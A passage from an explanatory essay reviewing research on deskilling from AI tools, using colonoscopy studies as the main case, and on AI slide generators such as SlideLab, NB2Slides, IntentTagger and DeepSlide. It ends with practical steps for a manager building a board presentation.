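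The size of the benefit depends on how it is measured. Graders scored the letters on the same five principles that the tool applied, so anyone who copied its style would do well. When other readers used the letters to choose which of two applicants to interview, applicants who had practised with AI were chosen 54 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for those who had practised alone. There was no difference between the AI group and the editors' pupils. Practising alone was also a weak comparison, because a day later it had helped no more than not practising.

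A cover letter has a familiar form, and the participants started from one that already contained the applicant's details, so they could improve it without reading a long source or deciding what the evidence supported. The experiment is good evidence that a beginner can learn a document's style from an AI-written example, and it gives some support to the suggestion that a new employee should study a good slide deck before building one.

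### The endoscopists

The leading evidence that professionals can lose an ability comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to check the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI tools can mark suspicious spots on the screen. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, examined records from four Polish centres that introduced such a tool in late 2021 and switched it on or off depending on the date. The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

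The doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4 per cent of 795 patients in the three months before the tool arrived, and in 22.4 per cent of the 648 patients they examined without AI in the three months after. The fall of 6 percentage points was unlikely to be chance (p = 0.0089) and remained after adjustment for patients' age and sex. The researchers suggest that doctors who get used to the tool become less motivated and less focused when it is off.

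The study was a before-and-after comparison with no group of doctors who never used AI, and other things changed at the same time. Poland suspended its bowel cancer screening programme in January 2022, so the centres took more patients from the waiting list and the number of colonoscopies in the study rose from 795 to 1,382. The doctors may have been busier, and the researchers had no record of how long they spent looking. Doctors using AI found adenomas in 25.3 per cent of patients, which is also lower than the rate before the tool arrived, although that difference could be chance. If the tool helps and only unaided skill had declined, one would expect them to find more than before. Something about the patients or the workload may have lowered the rates both with and without AI.

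In Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, warned against concluding that AI alone had caused the fall. In a published reply, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) accepted the finding but proposed calling it "skill reallocation". They argue that when a tool reliably takes over part of a job, doctors practise that part less and attend to others. In their view, this is unsafe only if nobody preserves the skills needed when the tool fails or misleads. They recommend regular practice with the AI off. Budzyń and colleagues answered that their study was meant to generate hypotheses and that trials are still needed to determine whether the effect is genuine.

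A later trial in Norway did not find this effect. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period of using AI. The table gives the share of colonoscopies in which the doctors found a polyp at least 5 millimetres across.

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
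|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

AI helped the less experienced doctors while they had it. Neither group did significantly better or worse afterwards than at the start, but a modest loss is still possible. For the experienced doctors, the margin of error includes a fall of roughly 5 points, nearly as large as the Polish one. Three of the less experienced doctors did 25 or fewer examinations in the final phase.

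The two studies also measured different things. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days when the researchers measured their unaided work, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the loss may disappear once the tool is gone, which would make it more like a habit of waiting for the tool's marks than a lost ability. The Norwegian measure would also miss a decline in finding the smallest polyps.

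Okumura, Kudo and colleagues (2025), in *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection*, analysed 4,712 colonoscopies performed over three years at a single centre where half the rooms had AI. They found no decline in the rooms without it. Doctors could have improved for other reasons in that time, which could hide a loss of skill. An editorial, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, calls the result reassuring but notes that the research team included developers of the AI system.

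### Testing for deskilling in writers

Liu, Christian and colleagues tested fractions and reading, Shen and Tamkin tested programming, and Budzyń and colleagues studied the search for adenomas. Only the Middlebury and cover-letter experiments involved writing, and the first followed people for a week and the second for a day. None of these studies followed writers over months, so they can't show whether regular use of a drafting tool makes an experienced writer worse.

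Colonoscopy is also a poor guide to what such a study would find. Looking for polyps is a single task that doctors repeat hundreds of times a year, and researchers can count the results. Writing a report combines several abilities, which may not fade at the same rate. A manager who edits AI-generated slide decks every week still practises judging sentences, but gets little practice in choosing ten points from forty pages.

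A suitable study would recruit people who already write reports well and randomly give half of them a drafting tool for six months. At the start and end, everyone would write a report from an unfamiliar source without AI. Graders who didn't know who had used the tool would check whether the writers had chosen the important findings and kept the caveats on them. Another test after a month without the tool would help to distinguish a lost ability from a temporary habit, a question the Polish and Norwegian results leave open. Participants would also have to correct some flawed AI drafts, because someone who can no longer select evidence well may not notice a tool's poor choices.

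The manager could easily adapt Van de Sande and colleagues' advice to practise with the AI off by occasionally building a deck by hand, choosing one with a distant deadline so that the slower method doesn't make the talk worse. How often someone would need to do this is unknown, and a manager who presents to the board twice a year might not get much practice even by building every deck by hand.

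## Slide generators, storytelling and refinement by the presenter

Someone reading a report can go back to an unclear page, but an audience usually sees each slide once and depends on the presenter to explain it, connect it to the next one and answer questions about what it leaves out. Correcting slide six would not help the presenter answer a board member who asked why the other two offices saw no change.

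A talk also needs a story, meaning points chosen, ordered and emphasized to suit one audience. The manager could use the same forty-page report to advise a board on whether to buy the scheduling system for every office, or to show office supervisors how to run it. The board needs the results, the doubts about them and the cost, while the supervisors need practical details, so ten accurate slides could easily suit neither group.

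### How presenters settle on a story

In *When Constraints Limit and Inspire*, Zeng, Kuang and Zhao (2026) interviewed ten researchers, nine of them doctoral students, about how they prepare academic talks. All ten borrowed slides from earlier decks. They began by thinking about their audience, purpose and time limit, but often lost track of these while working on individual slides. They usually remembered the time limit when they had a draft and needed to trim it. Presenters therefore seem to work out much of the story while cutting and rearranging material, work that a slide generator can take over.

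Zeng and colleagues then built ReSlide, a slide editor that keeps the audience and the time limit in view. It doesn't generate slides. The presenter describes the audience, sets the total time and divides the talk into sections, giving each a number of minutes and a level of emphasis. An important section turns red if it has at most half the time of a less important one.

Twelve experienced presenters each had 30 minutes to make a deck with ReSlide and 30 minutes to make another with a plain editor. On a seven-point scale, their median rating for the story's coherence was 6.2 with ReSlide and 4.2 with the plain editor, and they found the workload about the same. Some said they forgot about the audience when using the plain editor. The presenters were rating their own work. The researchers considered presentation quality too subjective to score and did not study delivery.

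*AI is a Useful Assistant, but it Won’t Make Your Presentation*, a post on the presentation-design website Presentation Zen, argues for slow preparation because the value of a talk comes from the presenter's own research and thinking, and instant decks deprive people, especially students, of time to reflect. It recommends starting with AI-assisted research, then spending a substantial period reading and organizing ideas away from the screen before returning to the computer to design the slides and practise. The post is an opinion based partly on research about learning, and it doesn't test the method. It also suggests spreading preparation over days or weeks, which isn't possible for a manager who has only an hour.

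### A whole deck from one request

*SLIDELAB* (Vats, Sharma and Wang, 2026) describes a system that turns a research paper into a conference deck. One language model reads the paper and proposes several plans, and another picks the plan with the most coherent flow. The plan gives each slide a title, a one-sentence takeaway and the material to draw on. Other models then write the slides, add figures, merge or reorder slides and check the claims against the paper. The presenter can still change the result, but has to work out the story from the finished slides.

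Fifteen volunteers, some of whom had written the papers being presented, compared SlideLab's decks with those of three other systems. They chose the deck they would use at a real conference, though nobody had to present it, and SlideLab won for 23 of 30 papers. To study audience questions, the researchers used language models to simulate a conference. The simulated audience saw only the slides, while the simulated presenter could consult the full paper. This is a sensible way to find gaps in a deck, because every deck gets an equally well-informed presenter. But it can't show whether a person who uses a generated deck will be able to answer questions, and the manager, unlike the simulated presenter, has barely read the source.

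In the simulation, a model also compared each slide with the paper. It found an average of 0.71 unsupported or incorrect items per slide in SlideLab's decks, and between 0.98 and 2.08 in those of four other systems. At SlideLab's rate, a ten-slide deck would contain about seven such items. The manager's report may be easier to condense than a research paper, and the model's count may be wrong, but the figures are a good reason to check a deck even after the tool has checked it.

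Layout can affect the content too. *Beyond Code and Pixels* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2026) presents a slide generator with two modes. In one, an image model proposes a layout and a language model writes text to fit it. In the other, the text comes first and the layout has to accommodate it. With the layout-first mode, a small box might have room for "Overtime down 12%" but not for the qualifier "in one office". Zhou and colleagues intend the text-first mode for cases where the wording must stay exact, so it would suit a slide like this one.

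Automation can extend to the talk itself. *PASS* (Aggarwal and Bhand, 2025) generates the slides, writes a script for each one and produces a recording in an artificial voice. Aggarwal and Bhand tested the system on 81 research papers, using a language model to score the slides for coherence, repetition and relevance. They acknowledge that human evaluation is essential to validate the spoken part, and suggest that a future version could answer the audience's questions. Someone is still responsible for the content of such a talk, even if nobody has to prepare to deliver it.

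### A draft for data scientists to rework

*Telling Stories from Computational Notebooks* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2022) presents NB2Slides, a tool that drafts part of a slide deck and leaves the rest for the presenter to write. It is for data scientists, who often do their analysis in notebooks, which combine code, results and notes. The user specifies whether the audience is technical and how much detail to include. The software then matches parts of the notebook to a standard outline and summarizes the code as bullet points. For a non-technical audience, it moves details such as data cleaning to an appendix.

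When a section depends on knowledge outside the notebook, such as the purpose of the work or its legal risks, the software leaves the writing to the user and inserts examples and instructions as placeholders. Clicking a generated slide highlights the parts of the notebook it came from, so the user can check it without searching the whole notebook.

Zheng and colleagues tested NB2Slides with 12 data scientists. After a tutorial, each had five minutes to read an unfamiliar notebook about predicting the quality of red wine and 20 minutes to prepare slides for a ten-minute talk to a client's executives. The software produced 15 slides, eight of them with generated content, and the final decks averaged 12.8. Participants mostly revised the generated slides and added few of their own.

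In many edits, participants added meaning that the code did not contain. One generated line read "Fit the model and predict accuracy", and a participant changed "accuracy" to "wine quality". Another participant replaced a line about computing a score with one about the aim of matching human wine experts' judgements. These changes required some understanding of the model's purpose, so they are better evidence of thought than grammar corrections would be.

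Less reassuringly, most of the slides that participants deleted were ones they had to write themselves, including those on ethical and legal issues and on interpreting the model. Time was short, and some of these slides may have been irrelevant to the talk, but leaving blanks for the presenter doesn't guarantee that the presenter will think about them.

One participant checked the first two or three slides, found them accurate and trusted the rest. Asked later about a system that generated everything, the same person promised to check its slides at least twice. The notebook in the study was tidy, so trusting the remaining slides may have done no harm there. In a separate test on 21 notebooks, the software put between 17 and 48 per cent of bullet points in the wrong section, depending on the section. When error rates vary that much, three accurate slides are weak evidence that the others are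 accurate.

Most participants wanted a person to stay involved. Four thought full automation was impossible, and all but one said they would still need to intervene. One participant said that after a month of work on a model, they would rather spend a day or two on the slides to "get the stories out".

Zheng and colleagues warn that long-term users might trust the tool too much and become "less prepared for storytelling and answering questions". They consider the risk minimal because participants actively refined the slides. This is weak evidence, since a 20-minute session can't show the effect of long-term use. The task description mentioned a question period, but nobody gave the talk or answered a question. Unlike the manager, the tool's intended users did the analysis themselves, so they already know much of what an audience might ask.

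### Control through small choices

*Intent Tagging* (Gmeiner, Marquardt and colleagues, 2025) describes a different way to keep the presenter involved. Its tool, IntentTagger, replaces a long written request with short tags such as "Audience: New Employees" or "Number of slides: 10". The user can write tags, choose from the tool's suggestions or attach selected passages from a document. The tool generates an outline from the tags and then the slides, and the user can change a tag and regenerate either.

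Twelve employees of a large software company used IntentTagger and the AI features of PowerPoint, for ten minutes each, to turn an encyclopedia article about Marie Curie or Nikola Tesla into six slides for teenagers. On a six-point scale, they rated their control over the result 2.67 points higher with IntentTagger than with PowerPoint, and their awareness of their own intentions 1.58 points higher. One participant said the tags made them more explicit about their audience.

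The comparison was an easy one for IntentTagger, because PowerPoint's chatbot kept producing 20 slides no matter how participants asked for six. Almost any tool that followed the instruction would have felt easier to control. PowerPoint's AI features may well have improved since then.

In another task, participants made a seven-slide deck about a hobby. They finished with an average of 17.5 active tags, and about three-quarters of these (ranging from 50 to 96 per cent) came from the tool's suggestions, including suggested images. Participants often changed a suggested tag before using it, and they knew their hobbies well enough to recognize a poor idea. Still, like the writers in *Reactive Writers*, they felt in control while the tool supplied most of the options. Someone making a deck from a report they hadn't read would find it harder to notice that no tag mentioned the warning on page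 31.

Several participants wanted to lock parts of the deck, because regenerating it could change a colour or font they had already chosen. One said of a colour, "I want to be able to anchor it." A lock would be even more useful for facts, because if the manager corrected a claim on slide six and then asked for a shorter deck, the original claim might return.

### Settling the story before the slides

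In human-in-the-loop refinement, a person decides and edits at several stages, not only at the end. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *DeepSlide*, divide the preparation of a talk into four such stages:

1. The user describes the audience, length, focus and style in a conversation. The tool proposes four versions of the story, each a chain of points with a time for every point.
2. The user picks a chain and can add, remove, reorder or reword its points and change their times. The tool then finds supporting passages in the source and writes slides and a matching script.
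3. The user revises the slides and script by typing or speaking, and can add effects such as zooming in on part of a figure.
4. The user rehearses. The tool can read the script aloud in an imitation of the user's voice, suggest where to slow down or cut, and list three likely audience questions for each slide.

A chain is easier to revise than a finished deck. The manager could see "overtime savings" allotted two minutes and ask whether it deserved that much time, before a slide made the point look settled. But Ghosh and colleagues found that people can accept a faulty plan too.

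The table shows who makes each decision.

| Decision | Full deck at once | NB2Slides | DeepSlide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Audience | User, in the request | User chooses technical or non-technical | User describes it in conversation |
| Order of points | Tool | Standard outline, which the user can change | Tool proposes four, user chooses and edits |
| Purpose and recommendations | Tool | User, with examples to follow | Tool drafts, user edits |
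| Time for each point | Usually left to the presenter | Presenter | Tool proposes, user adjusts |
| Spoken words | Presenter, or the tool in PASS | Presenter | Tool writes a script |
| Answers to questions | Presenter | Presenter | Presenter, with practice questions |

DeepSlide gives the presenter more control over the story than NB2Slides does, but it also writes the script. A presenter who reads that script aloud may never have to put the argument into their own words.

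Yang and colleagues compared DeepSlide with six other systems on research papers from 20 fields, using written profiles of what a presenter might want. DeepSlide had the highest average score for delivery, 0.76 out of 1, compared with 0.73 for the runner-up. Software and language models calculated these scores from the slides and scripts, so they don't measure how well a person delivered a talk. One part of the score shows the difference:

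Pacing score = ½ × (evenness of time across slides + the smaller of 1 and transition phrases ÷ 4)

The first half of this measure gives a higher score for spending about the same time on every slide, although a good presenter might want to spend longer on the most important one. A script with four transition phrases gets full marks on the second half, even if someone reads it badly.

When the researchers removed the chain of points, the delivery score fell from 0.68 to 0.44, which also seems to support planning the story first. Much of that drop may have occurred because the software no longer worked properly, since the share of runs that produced a usable deck fell from 75 to 12 per cent. The result also doesn't show that a person who edits the chain gives a better talk.

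### Effects on the presenter's skill

No published experiments appear to compare what presenters remember, how they speak or how well they answer questions after using generated slides and after building their own. Zheng et al. and Gmeiner et al. watched people revise generated slides, but neither team planted errors to see how many the presenters would catch.

The idea that slide generators weaken storytelling is therefore an inference from studies of writing and learning, such as the water experiment and Shen and Tamkin's study of engineers. The inference holds only if choosing a story depends on practice in the same way as the skills in those studies.

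Rehearsal could make the loss smaller for talks than for essays. Presenters often rehearse after the slides are finished, and explaining a deck aloud may reveal what they don't understand. None of the writing experiments included a similar step. To test the effect on presenters, researchers could randomly give some of them a generated deck, then have everyone give the talk and answer the same unexpected questions.

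### The manager's ten slides

The manager can borrow from these designs without special software. The times below add up to the available hour, but they are only a suggestion because nobody has tested the whole sequence.

| Step | Minutes | Experimental support |
|---|---|---|
| Write the main claim and order | 15 | Indirect: working without AI helped recall when people had 30 minutes, but not when they had 10 |
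| Generate the slides | 5 | Good evidence that AI saves time on email, but none here for the quality of talks |
| Check and cut | 20 | Reviewers can find errors but often miss them; tracing every figure to a page is untested |
| Rehearse without slides | 10 | Indirect: people remember words they produce better than words they read |
| Answer hostile questions | 10 | None for talks |

After reading the results pages and asking the tool which warnings those pages leave out, the manager might write this main claim for the board: "Overtime fell by 12 per cent in one of three offices, but that office also hired extra staff, so we should extend the trial before buying the system." The order of the slides follows from the decision the board has to make. They could begin with the recommendation, give the results for all three offices, explain the doubt about the extra staff and finish with the cost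 of a longer trial.

The manager then gives the tool the claim, the order and the page numbers along with the report. The manager should also ask it to keep the claim's qualifications, because a tool asked only for a persuasive deck might drop them. If the slides need major changes, it is safer to regenerate them before correcting individual facts, so that the new version doesn't undo the corrections.

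The manager first checks the figures that support the recommendation, tracing each to the page it came from. After that, the manager can cut any slide that doesn't help the board decide. A detailed table of overtime by office could go in an appendix, as technical details do in NB2Slides, so that it is available if someone asks.

To rehearse, the manager closes the deck and explains the argument aloud. Presentation Zen describes active recall, or retrieving material from memory, as a well-supported learning method. Listening to a tool read the script would help with timing but wouldn't require the manager to remember anything. If the manager can't explain the extra staff, they should return to page 31, because the slide only summarizes the point.

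AI can help the manager prepare for hostile questions. DeepSlide generates practice questions from each slide, its script and measurements such as the estimated speaking time. These questions may miss problems that appear only in the source, so the manager should give the tool the full report and ask what a sceptical board member would challenge. Likely questions include what happened in the other two offices, what else changed that spring and why overtime is the right measure of success.

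The manager should answer each question aloud before reading any answer the tool suggests, then check the answer against the report. The report won't answer every question. It may not show how much of the fall came from the extra staff, for example, and the manager should be ready to tell the board so. If the manager can't explain why a claim is in the talk even after looking it up, they should probably cut its slide.
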